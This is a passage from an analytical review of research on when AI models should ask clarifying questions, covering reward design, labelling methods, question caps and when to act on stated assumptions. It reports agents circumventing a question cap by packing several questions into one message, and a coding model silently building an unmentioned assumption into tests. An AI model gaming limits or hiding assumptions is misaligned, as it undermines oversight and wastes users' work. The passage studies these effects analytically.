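The information reward had little effect on needless questions by itself, but together with the bonus it raised the ask rate by 11 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 9.3 on clear ones. Because clear requests were much more common, the model asked questions on roughly 34 more ambiguous requests and 150 more clear ones. This effect was probably indirect, because better questions led to better answers and the answer score then rewarded asking.

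The extra questions may still have been worthwhile for users who find a short question only slightly burdensome. The average answer score rose by 0.051, equivalent to about 100 more right answers over the whole test. The version with both rewards gave the best answers of the four, but its decisions matched the labels least often, at 76% compared with 82% to 84% for the others. A developer who chose the version that agreed best with the labels would therefore have rejected it.

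The bonus also improved the form of the questions. Without it, the share of failed questions roughly doubled. In some, the model asked something and then supplied a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user. In others, it restated the request and asked nothing.

### The size of the bonus and the choice of model

One might expect a bigger bonus to sharpen the model's decisions. Li and colleagues tried three sizes, changing all the nonzero entries in the bonus table together:

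| Size of bonus | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Answer score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.175 | 0.702 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.260 | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | 0.789 | 0.188 | 0.703 |

The two ask rates rise and fall together, so no bonus size produced more useful questions without also producing more needless ones. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 would avoid about 60 needless questions in every 1,000 requests and lose about 13 useful ones, but the answer score drops by 0.092. Asking fewer questions is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because the version trained with only the bonus asked even fewer and scored 0.744. A large bonus may mask differences in answer quality when GRPO standardises the scores, but that would not explain the equally poor result at 0.1. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, so chance differences between runs may account for much of the pattern.

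The starting model affected needless asking much more than the size of the bonus did. Li and colleagues applied the same recipe, without retuning it, to three other models.

| Starting model | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Answer score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.539 | 0.179 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.260 | 0.795 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.712 | 0.044 | 0.709 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.813 | 0.031 | 0.774 |

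Gemma asked about nearly as many ambiguous requests as Qwen2.5-7B but only an eighth as many clear ones. With PACIFIC's mix of requests, about one in six of the requests Gemma asked about would be clear, compared with three in five for Qwen2.5-7B. This is the study's best evidence that labelled clear requests can teach a model when not to ask, and it means the 26.0% is not inherent to the method. It is unknown why the models differ so much, and these results also come from single runs.

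Li and colleagues also gave the trained Qwen2.5-7B two sets of trivia questions unlike anything in its training. It asked a clarifying question in response to 5.6% of 500 questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% of 500 from NQ Open. They take these low rates as a sign that the model stays selective on new material. Some of its clarifying questions were sensible. For example, it asked which year a user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month".

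But low ask rates are good only if most of the questions were clear. AmbigNQ, another dataset in the same study, takes its questions from the same source as NQ Open and labels 79% of them ambiguous. By that standard, the model failed to ask about most of the ambiguous questions in NQ Open. It may have learned to recognise missing information in financial tables but not elsewhere.

### Labels from disagreement between models

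Labelling requests by hand is slow, and people word their requests in many different ways. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) produced about 10,000 training examples without human labels. Its method measures disagreement among five other models, though people sometimes describe it as using the model's own uncertainty.

1. Five different models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning.
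2. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the program computes the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. This is 0 when all five agree and rises as they scatter.
3. An entropy of 0.45 or more counts as a vote for asking. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50, so a single dissenter is enough.
4. Another model reads the request and votes on whether anything essential is missing.
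5. If the two votes differ, a further model decides.

The votes differed on 52.42% of the training examples, and the last model decided the labels for those. Two coin flips would differ about as often, so the votes can hardly be measuring the same thing.

Answers can also differ for reasons that a clarifying question wouldn't resolve. One of the five models may be wrong, or the request may have many good answers, such as a request for a cat's name. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a study of how to detect ambiguous questions, classifies open questions separately for this reason. It also excludes questions whose interpretations all lead to the same answer.

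Training on these doubtful labels still helped. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for the decision to ask, and the ask rates given here are calculated from those scores. On ClariLM-test, a set of synthetic requests, Llama 3.1 8B asked questions on about 67% of unclear requests before training and 83% after. On clear requests, its ask rate fell from about 47% to 20%. On CLAMBER, a broader benchmark, the rate rose from 56% to 74% on unclear requests but fell only from 47% to 44% on clear ones.

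### Labels from what happens next

A developer can also do without labels and find out whether asking helps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, pause a practice conversation and continue it several times with the same hidden user goal. In two continuations, the model carries on as it likes, and it may still ask questions of its own. In three others, it first asks about a particular missing detail. If $\bar{U}$ is the average score of a set of continuations, the value of the question is

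$$\bar{U}_{\text{ask}} - \bar{U}_{\text{carry on}}$$

A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this value from the conversation so far. In use, the system asks the most valuable question if the controller predicts a value above zero. Otherwise, the model continues without asking.

Unlike a fixed label, this approach accounts for what the particular model can do. In one example, the user requests a program that averages a column of a data file but doesn't specify which column. The untrained model used the first column. The trained model wrote a program that lets the user choose a column by name, so asking which column to use would have added little. Because a question can lose its value in this way, the method keeps collecting new comparisons during training. Freezing the controller early lowered average scores in all six settings tested.

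CLEAT's threshold of zero is a weakness because it leaves out the user's effort when a benchmark's score has no penalty for asking questions. Raising the threshold to match the burden a question places on the user would be an easy correction.

CLEAT and CLAIM were both tested on IN3, the benchmark of vague and clear instructions. CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its decision whether to ask was right 83.95% of the time, up from 65.74% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, while CLAIM's was right 87.04% of the time. Neither score beats that of a model that always asks, because so few of the test instructions are clear. The ask rates, some of which are calculated from the published scores, give a fairer comparison.

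| Model | Right decisions | Asked, 95 vague | Asked, 13 clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always asks | 87.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 78.70% | 87% | 85% |
| CLAIM | 87.04% | 92% | 46% |
| CLEAT | 83.95% | 85.6% | 28% |

CLEAT makes more mistakes than CLAIM overall but fewer on clear instructions. The test has only 13 clear instructions, so that ranking could easily change on a larger test. Unlike CLAIM, CLEAT was trained on IN3's own training tasks.

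### What the labels leave out

A model can learn to predict which requests one dataset labels ambiguous without learning to recognise ambiguity in general. Yang and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on IN3's human labels. On IN3's test instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 89.81% of the time, which was better than always asking. On CLAMBER, it asked for clarification on 57% of the unclear requests and 45% of the clear ones, nearly the same rates as before training.

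Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, took more care to stop a model from learning shortcuts. Their questions are about photographs. One asks whether a picture was taken in the first or second half of the year, and the answer depends on the hemisphere. For each ambiguous question, they wrote a clear version that adds the missing fact and another that adds an irrelevant fact, so a model cannot treat every longer question as clear. They then trained a separate classifier to decide whether to ask.

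Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, raised its ask rate on ambiguous questions from 38% to 83%. But its ask rate on clear questions also rose, from 19% to 43%, even though half of the questions in the dataset were clear. On ClearVQA, a different set of questions about images, the trained classifier's ask rate was 80% on ambiguous questions and 74% on clear ones. Including clear examples evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn what makes them clear.

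Faulty labels may partly explain the poor result on ClearVQA. For *AmbiSteer* (2026), an annotator checked 1,928 ClearVQA questions by hand, with access to the image and the original clear wording. The annotator judged only 51.6% to be ambiguous, 32.8% answerable as written, 5.9% too uncertain to call, and 9.6% of poor quality. A reward based on faulty labels would teach a model to ask for clarification when a question is already clear.

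Careful annotators also disagree. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, two of the authors labelled the same 150 questions and disagreed on 12% of them. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a request can be clear to one person and ambiguous to another, so some of these disagreements may have no right answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus reflects the annotators' judgement and could work less well for groups of users who phrase requests differently. They advise developers to readjust the bonus for their own users.

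Choosing better examples of clear requests might help. Randomly chosen ones are often easy to recognise, so a model learns little from them. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) adds hard ones, which look ambiguous alone but are clear given the earlier conversation. To find them, the researchers had a language model write ambiguous requests, and human reviewers picked out those that the conversation had already made clear. A model that learns from these examples has to check what the user has said before it asks.

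A yes-or-no label also leaves out how much a question would help. CIGAsk gives the same 0.3 for asking whether the ambiguity hardly affects the answer or changes it completely. CLEAT avoids this by measuring the gain from asking, but the result depends on how the simulated user replies.

How often a trained model asks can depend heavily on how useful the simulated user's replies are. Li and colleagues repeated their training with two smaller models in place of GPT-4o as the simulated user. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results hardly changed. Qwen2.5-3B gave a reply that fitted the user's intention in only one of eight cases checked. The model trained with it asked about 46% of ambiguous requests and 13% of clear ones, both about half the rates with GPT-4o. The labels and the bonus were the same, so the model seems to have asked less because the replies were less useful.

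Real users probably fall between these extremes. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 49% of the messages from GPT-4o playing a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% of those from people. So even with perfect labels, a model may learn to ask more often than real users' replies justify.

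## Can the price of a question be set for each user or situation?

A fixed bonus or penalty is the same for every user, but the burden of answering a question varies by person and situation. Someone at a desk may answer easily, while someone driving may not. A developer could train a separate model for each case, but it takes less work to train one model to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt, or to leave the model unchanged and limit how many questions it can ask.

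### Two prices in the prompt

Berant and colleagues put two numbers in the prompt, a price $\alpha$ for each clarifying question and a price $\beta$ for each word of the final answer. If a conversation has $n$ questions and a final answer of $m$ words, its reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha n - \beta m$$

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100, so an $\alpha$ of 2 means a question is worth asking only if it raises accuracy by more than 2 points.

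The price per word matters when the model answers for several readings of a request at once, because doing so saves a turn but makes the reply longer.

One of the sample questions in the prompt is "in what year did the first harry potter come out in the US?" The book came out in 1998 and the film in 2001. Suppose 85% of users mean the film, so guessing 2001 scores 85 on average. Asking "The book or the film?" leads to a correct one-word answer. Giving both dates is also correct but takes about 15 words. The table shows the average reward for each reply at three pairs of prices.

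| Price per question | Price per word | Guess | Ask | Give both dates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.7 | 84.3 | **97.3** | 89.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 84.9 | 79.9 | **98.5** |
| 20 | 5 | **80.0** | 75.0 | 25.0 |

The model should ask when the price of a question is low, give both dates when questions have a high price but words have a low one, and guess when both prices are high. The best reply also depends on how likely users are to mean each thing. If half of users meant the book, guessing would score only 45 in the last row, and the model should ask despite the high price.

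### Training with changing prices

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, by having it talk to another copy of itself that played the user.

1. The program picks a question and one of its possible meanings. The simulated user knows the meaning but passes on only the question.
2. The program picks $\alpha$ from 0, 2 and 20, and $\beta$ from 0.1, 0.7 and 5, and puts both in the assistant's prompt.
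3. The assistant can ask one clarifying question. It then gives either a single answer or an answer for several readings, and the user takes their final answer from it.
4. After many such conversations about the same question, the program works out which sequence of moves earned the highest average reward at each pair of prices.
5. The assistant learns to imitate the best conversations that followed that sequence. The whole process runs three times.

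Averaging over sequences reduces the credit for lucky guesses because it also counts wrong guesses. After one round, simply imitating the highest-scoring conversations gave a reward of −11.5 on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, compared with 2.0 with averaging. On PACIFIC, the financial dataset, the difference was only about one point.

The published procedure may still favour guessing somewhat, because it discards conversations with very low accuracy before computing the averages. Some wrong guesses therefore don't count against guessing. In the first round, this filter removed 66% of the AmbigQA conversations.

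### Did the model follow the prices?

The table shows how often the model asked a clarifying question, averaged over all the prices. The oracle is a reference policy that, for each question and pair of prices, picks in hindsight the sequence of moves with the highest average reward.

| Policy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompted only | 66.83% | 64.78% | 17.99% | 4.82% |
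| Trained | 40.25% | 26.46% | 42.86% | 20.56% |
| Oracle | 35.78% | 20.03% | 43.46% | 15.60% |

On AmbigQA, training more than halved the share of clear requests on which the model asked a question. On PACIFIC, training raised that share from about 5% to 21%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model learned to over-ask, because these averages include conversations with no penalty for asking, where a needless question doesn't lower the score. The oracle also asked questions on about 16% to 20% of clear requests, perhaps because asking and answering score almost the same when there is no penalty, so chance decides between them. The gap between the trained model and the oracle is a better guide to over-asking. It was 6.4 percentage points on AmbigQA and 5.0 on PACIFIC.

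On AmbigQA, the trained model asked less often as the price rose, from 55% of conversations when questions were free to 43% at a price of 2 and 18% at a price of 20. It also adjusted smoothly to prices between those it had trained on. These rates combine clear and ambiguous requests, so they do not show how often it asked about clear requests when the price was high.

The trained model's choices on individual questions were less reliable. When the price per question rose from 0 to 20, the best policy started or stopped asking for clarification on some user questions. The trained model made the right change in 45% of those cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When the price per word rose from 0.1 to 5, it correctly started or stopped answering for several readings in only 9% of cases on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. A developer can therefore use the prices to control how much the model asks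 overall, but not to ensure that it drops the right clarifying questions.

The benefit also differed between the datasets. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, the trained model earned a reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always giving a single answer. On AmbigQA, a version trained only to give direct answers came close to the model that used the prices, earning 3.6 compared with 6.6 on ambiguous questions and 31.0 compared with 31.4 on clear ones.

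Answering for several readings helped less than the Harry Potter example suggests. When the untrained model had to answer this way every time, its accuracy on ambiguous PACIFIC questions was 54.6, compared with 52.3 for single answers and 62.7 for asking first. The example assumes that the list of answers always includes the right one, but a model can include it only if it thinks of what the user meant. If the model asks instead, the user can tell it.

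Stating a price to a model without this training can make it ask more as the price rises. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when questions were free, 34% at a price of 2 and 50% at a price of 20. Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the price rose, going from 34% to 22%, but it answered for several readings so often that it earned less on ambiguous questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The untrained Gemma also asked more on AmbigQA as the price rose. Berant and colleagues conclude that it cannot reason about numerical prices. The rise suggests that a high number may draw the model's attention to the option of asking.

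### Where would the price come from?

Berant and colleagues assume that someone supplies the prices, and suggest that developers could infer them from users' feedback. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant that remembers its user can do this by itself, using four simulated users over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about such things as when the assistant should act without checking and how it should ask for missing information, but they showed them only through their reactions.

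Without any memory, assistants chose the setting that the user preferred 49.6% of the time, little better than the 45.2% expected by chance. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. One system later retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant again chose to contact the user freely. A simpler system, which keeps a file of notes and puts all of it in the prompt, reached 59.2%, but it often applied a work preference to personal matters, or the reverse.

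The assistants almost always chose the right setting when the prompt stated it, but their replies did not always follow it. For five of the settings, only 60% of replies followed the user's preference well, compared with 95% for the others. Two of those five concerned how to collect missing information, and for these the assistants mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions.

Memory helps agents avoid asking questions the user has already answered. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, agents with more of the user's history asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary, but the agents did not get better at recognising what the history didn't cover.

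Another option is to let the model learn about limited patience from simulated users. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid details from descriptions of pictures and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by asking questions. They trained one copy with users who answered every question, and another with users who stopped answering after a random number of questions, which the model wasn't told in advance.

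Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient users. In those tests, the copy trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, and the copy trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. When the copies could decide when to stop, the one trained with impatient users asked patient users 4.8 fewer questions than there were hidden details, while the other asked 1.9 fewer. It had apparently learned to ask everyone less, although neither copy had practised deciding when to stop. The copies weren't told how patient a user was, as they would be with a stated price, and could only find out when the user stopped replying.

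### A cap on questions in use

A cap on the optional questions in each task requires neither a price nor further training. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) calls this cap an interruption budget. It applies to every task, whereas a model trained to meet an average budget can exceed it in some conversations. Identity checks and confirmations that the company's policy requires do not count toward the cap. Once an agent has used up its budget, the software blocks further questions and prompts the agent to continue with the information it has.

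The researchers measured the burden with a user-attention cost, which takes account of the content of each question as well as the number of questions. A language model rates how easy each question is to read, $r$, from 0 to 20. It also rates how useful the reply is likely to be, $v$, from 0 to 10, without seeing the reply. The total for a conversation is

$$A = \sum_{\text{questions}} \left[1 + \left(1-\frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right)\right]$$

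Each question adds between 1 and 3 units. A readable and useful question with $r = 16$ and $v = 8$ adds 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the user has already given the answer and $v$ is only 1, the same wording adds 2.1 units. A question gets a high value only if it asks for information that is missing from the conversation, that the agent cannot look up, that the task requires and that the user can supply.

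Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks, using simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The table compares each cap with unlimited asking.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Total score kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The agents kept most of their total score largely because they could earn much of it without asking questions. They averaged about 35 points out of 100 with no questions and 49 with unlimited questions. A cap of one question removed half of that 14-point gain, so the last column better shows what users lose.

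In these results, the questions that agents asked beyond a limit of three added about 1.8 points for each unit of user attention they took. The limit therefore benefits only users who would give up more than that to save one unit of attention.

Telling agents to ask sparingly and concisely reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. Each agent decided for itself what "sparingly" meant, whereas the software enforced the cap.

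Because a cap limits the number of messages, agents can get around it by putting several questions in one message. Under a cap of one, 64% of messages contained more than one question, up from 52% without a cap, though the number of individual questions still fell by 68%. Stating a generous cap can also encourage questions. In the shopping tasks, agents asked 1.3 times per task without a limit, and a cap of three raised the demand on users' attention by 10%.

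The best cap on questions depends on the task. In shopping, where one message could cover several preferences, a cap of one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with only 20% to 35% in the other three kinds of task. On a separate set of research tasks, where users held up to 20 clues, caps of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by just 16% on average and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

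The best limit on questions also depends on the model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. For a user who values a unit of attention at 3 points, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. Any single limit for all the models would therefore be too low for the first group or too high for the second.

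### Choosing which questions to spend the budget on

A cap does not stop an agent from wasting its one question, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step. Before the agent sends an optional question, the same model checks the draft against a record of everything the user has said and the agent's notes on what it has found. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it.

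Under the same caps, the review reduced the attention used by another 13% and lowered the score by less than one point. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the record, the review removed useful and useless questions about equally, and agents scored slightly lower than capped agents that used the same amount of attention but had no review.

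The review also blocked some questions that the agent should have asked. In the shopping tasks, it often treated the options on a product page as the shopper's choice. A page that lists the available waist sizes does not show which size the shopper wants. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, scores in the shopping tasks rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tested. The same change seemed to lower scores in early tests on retail support, so they used it only for shopping. Ratings of question value alone would not have revealed this error, because blocked questions are not rated.

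To check the attention cost against human opinion, two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without seeing the scores. In half the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The usefulness rating alone matched their judgments 74% of the time. Ease of reading and question length each matched 57% of the time, little better than chance. Pointless questions therefore seem to tire people more than long ones do.

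This supports including usefulness in the cost, but it does not show that a useless question is exactly twice as burdensome as a perfect one, which the formula assumes. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights in advance, and when they paired conversations with equal numbers of questions, they used only pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit. The annotators also only read the conversations and did not answer the questions themselves.

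### Several agents and one person

A question can also delay the answers to other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One asks which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. The other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person answers one agent, the other has to wait.

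In their mathematical model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for that information or do other work on the task, even while a question is waiting for an answer. The person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question per period. The model adds a penalty for each search, question and answer, and for each period in which a task remains unfinished.

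Suppose the person is always available, and one search finds any information that is in the records. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain the information it needs. Task B has a delay cost of 1 per period and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply its information. Searches, questions and answers have very small costs. The table shows the expected total cost.

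| Waiting tasks | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | **6.100** | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | **7.360** |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, even though A and B are unchanged. If the person answers A while B's agent searches, the search will probably fail, so B will need the next answer and C will have to wait. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, the search will probably succeed and C can go next. Wang and colleagues use this example to prove that no priority score based on each task alone always gives the best order.

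It follows that no fixed price for a question can be right in every situation either. In the simplest case, two tasks with delay costs $w_1$ and $w_2$ both need the person, and neither agent has other work to do. The person should answer the more urgent question, and the other task waits an extra $1/a$ periods on average. The added cost of sharing the person is

$$\frac{\min(w_1, w_2)}{a}$$

If the delay penalties are 4 and 1, sharing adds a penalty of 2 when the person is available half the time and 4 when the person is available a quarter of the time.

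A higher ask rate is not always a sign of over-asking, because in the model an agent can also have a reason to ask early that is unrelated to hedging. An agent with no other work should often search before it asks, since it would only be waiting for the reply. If it has other work, it can ask at once and keep working until the answer arrives. In one worked case, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when a single unit of other work is added, and asking early is still the best policy. Letting agents withdraw a question when they find the answer themselves also makes early questions less risky, so the person may answer more of them even as the total cost falls.

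Wang and colleagues turned these ideas into a policy that adds up the cost of sharing for every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its total cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. That was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task and 29% lower than searching once before asking. A policy that ignored the other tasks had a total cost only about 1% higher at this size, but the saving from considering them grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

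They also ran the policies with GPT-6.1-Sol agents handling four purchases at a time and a scripted person answering. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the agents asked 3.0 questions per set of purchases under their policy and 4.0 under the policy that ignored the other tasks. Their policy lowered the total cost by 11% on average, but there were only ten sets and the saving varied widely between them. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies led to the same choices.

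In the model, an agent never acts on a guess, every answer is correct, and the person takes one question at a time. Real users often return after a break and answer several questions together, so having many questions waiting would be less of a problem. An agent that could guess and correct its work later might not need to ask at all. Wang and colleagues suggest adding both possibilities to the model.

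## When is it better to answer under a stated assumption?

A model that has reached its cap on questions may still be unsure what the user means. It can answer under the most likely reading and say which reading it used, as in the reply "73,260, taking you to mean the end of 2019" to the operating-loss question. If that reading is right, the user has the answer without another turn. If the user meant 2018, they can say so and get the other figure, and each side will have sent two messages, the same as if the model had asked first.

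The basic asking rule leaves out the option of answering under a stated assumption because it treats the first answer as final. If the user can correct the answer, a wrong guess may be little more trouble for them than a question would have been.

### The break-even probability

Let $p$ now be the chance that the likeliest reading is the one the user means, and suppose that the model answers correctly once it has the right reading. A question puts a burden $c$ on the user every time. A stated assumption puts a small burden $s$ on them every time, for reading one more sentence, and a further burden $k$ if it is wrong. This $k$ covers reading the unwanted answer, writing a correction and waiting for a new answer. On average, the assumption is less burdensome when

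$$s + (1-p)k < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c-s}{k}$$

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe without saying whether they want thick American pancakes or thin French ones. Suppose also that reading "These are the thick American kind" takes 2 seconds, reading and answering a clarifying question takes 20, and correcting a wrong assumption takes 30. Stating an assumption then takes less time on average than asking if the assumption has more than a 0.40 chance of being right (1 − (20 − 2)/30). With only two readings, the likelier one always has a chance of at least 0.50, so with these times the model should never ask. If the model is 80% sure, stating the assumption takes 8 seconds of the user's time on average. With three equally likely readings, it would take 22 seconds on average, so asking would be slightly better.

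Suppose a user with two contacts called Alex tells a banking assistant to send Alex £500. The assistant sends the money to the one the user pays more often and says so. The user can correct the assistant, but that doesn't bring the money back. If recovering it takes two hours of phone calls, $k$ is 7,200 seconds and the break-even probability rises to 0.9975. An assistant that was 95% sure would take 362 seconds of the user's time on average by assuming and 20 by asking. It would also have to distinguish a 99% chance of being right from a 99.75% chance, which is probably finer than it can judge. For actions like this, a fixed rule to confirm first is safer than calculating whether to ask.

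The assistant could instead prepare the transfer and wait for approval, but that takes a turn every time, just as a clarifying question does. The case for acting on a stated assumption would be stronger if the bank held each payment for ten minutes, because a user who spotted the mistake in time could cancel.

Requests that look harmless can also have irreversible consequences. If someone wants a cake recipe for a school party, it is dangerous for the model to offer one with nuts and say it assumes no one is allergic. A recipe without nuts works whether or not anyone has a nut allergy, so the model doesn't need to assume or ask.

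### When the assumption goes unread

The calculation so far relies on the user noticing a wrong assumption. Users skim, and someone who copies a figure out of a reply may never read the sentence around it. If $v$ is the chance that the user notices the error and $H$ is the harm when they don't, the average burden of a wrong assumption is

$$vk + (1-v)H$$

and this replaces $k$ in the break-even formula. Suppose an unnoticed error costs the pancake cook ten minutes and the bank customer two hours, and that users miss one error in ten.

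| Case | Average burden of a wrong assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pancakes, user notices every error | 30 seconds | 40% |
| Pancakes, user misses one error in ten | 87 seconds | 79% |
| Transfer held for ten minutes, user misses one error in ten | 747 seconds | 97.6% |
| Transfer sent at once | 7,200 seconds | 99.75% |

Even for pancakes, a small amount of inattention nearly doubles the confidence the model needs. The hold on the transfer helps, but the assistant should still ask unless it is almost certain.

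The same figures show when an assumption is worth stating. In the pancake example, an unnoticed error wastes 570 seconds more than a noticed one. If the model is 80% sure, the 2-second sentence saves time on average if it raises the chance of noticing an error by more than about 2 percentage points. If the model is 99% sure, the sentence has to raise that chance by about 35 points. A model should therefore state its doubtful assumptions and leave out the nearly certain ones, since including those would also make the doubtful ones easier to miss.

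### Long tasks and finished-looking plans

In a long task, $k$ grows with every step that depends on the assumption. Leth (2026), in *The model won’t question your premise*, describes a case from developing a food-diary app with Claude Code. The app tries to work out which food is causing a user's symptoms, so Leth tested it on invented diaries with a known trigger food. The model wrote the tests so that this food made the imaginary person ill about half the times they ate it. Real users would mostly have milder reactions, which are much harder to detect. Leth ran six rounds of tests and tuned the app on the results before changing that figure, which invalidated the earlier results.

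The model had never mentioned the 50% figure, so this case is an argument against silent assumptions. A note in the first round might have made the other five rounds unnecessary. But if Leth had overlooked the note, it would not have helped, and each round would still have added work to redo.

Suppose an agent works for half an hour before the user sees anything, and the user must wait for it to redo the work if its assumption is wrong. With the pancake example's figures for reading and asking, the break-even probability that the assumption is right is about 99%. An agent that has the user's attention at the start of such a task should usually ask.

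If the user has gone out for an hour, working under a stated assumption becomes better than asking. An agent that asks does nothing until the user returns, while one that assumes may have the work ready by then. If it guessed wrong, it can start again and finish no later than if it had waited. This holds only if the agent can discard the wrong work without harm. This reasoning supports Anthropic's advice that unattended agents should go ahead with reversible steps.

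An agent can also reduce $k$ by showing its assumptions early. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking can present a plan at the start of its work in ChatGPT, so the user can redirect it before it finishes. But the user has to be watching, which takes some of the attention a question would have taken.

Another objection is that a stated guess can anchor the user, who may accept a reading they wouldn't have chosen. Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, reports this from reviewing Claude Code's plans. When a plan looked finished, Leth corrected the details but left its overall shape alone. The plans also didn't distinguish deliberate choices from defaults. In one, the model proposed storing a user's list of categories in an app's settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices and learned that the categories would not carry over,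 which led to a redesign of how the app stored its data.

Labelling the assumption ("this assumes one device") would have made that problem easier to spot, but it might not have stopped Leth from editing the plan instead of rethinking it. These are one developer's impressions, and a question can anchor people too, since "thick or thin?" makes a user less likely to think of waffles. But an assumption comes with finished work, which gives the user a reason to settle for it. Anchoring therefore probably matters most when the user has not yet decided what they want.

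### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, as the break-even formula does. Trivial questions "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". The model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear. OpenAI's examples of harmful mistakes involve a financial transaction and a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex.

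The Spec includes several worked examples:

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless it remembers which one the user supports |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Translate a program into JavaScript and output only code | Pick a runtime environment and name it in a comment |
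| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication |

Most of these examples fit the formula. Rochester, New York, is the larger city, so the user is more likely to mean that one. Three well-known teams are called the Giants, and a user given the wrong roster would read a long list for nothing. A wrong guess about a pill could be dangerous. The card example is less clear-cut. OpenAI reasons that a completely generic card would not advance the conversation, but a user who saw one might find it easier to describe what they wanted.

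In the JavaScript example, the output may go to a program that would break if it received a question instead of code. The model can then state its assumption only in a code comment, though possibly nobody will read it.

OpenAI says an agent should announce actions that a request logically requires without waiting for approval, but ask for confirmation before actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. Where possible, it should also ask its questions while doing preliminary work. This combines asking with working under an assumption, since the user can reply at any point and the agent loses only the work that the reply contradicts. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that agents should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones.

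OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. The latest revision, of 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar", so the advice on assumptions has probably kept its substance, though its wording may have changed.

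Anthropic's published advice puts more weight on pausing when a request is ambiguous, so the two companies' advice could lead to different replies when someone who is present makes a short request.

Models don't always follow written guidance. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their own developers' rules. It split OpenAI's Spec into 46 statements, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each, and used one of the developer's own models to judge whether each response complied. It did the same with Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and Google's rules for Sparrow, an earlier system. OpenAI's models complied 75.9% of the time, Anthropic's 81.6% and Google's 64%.

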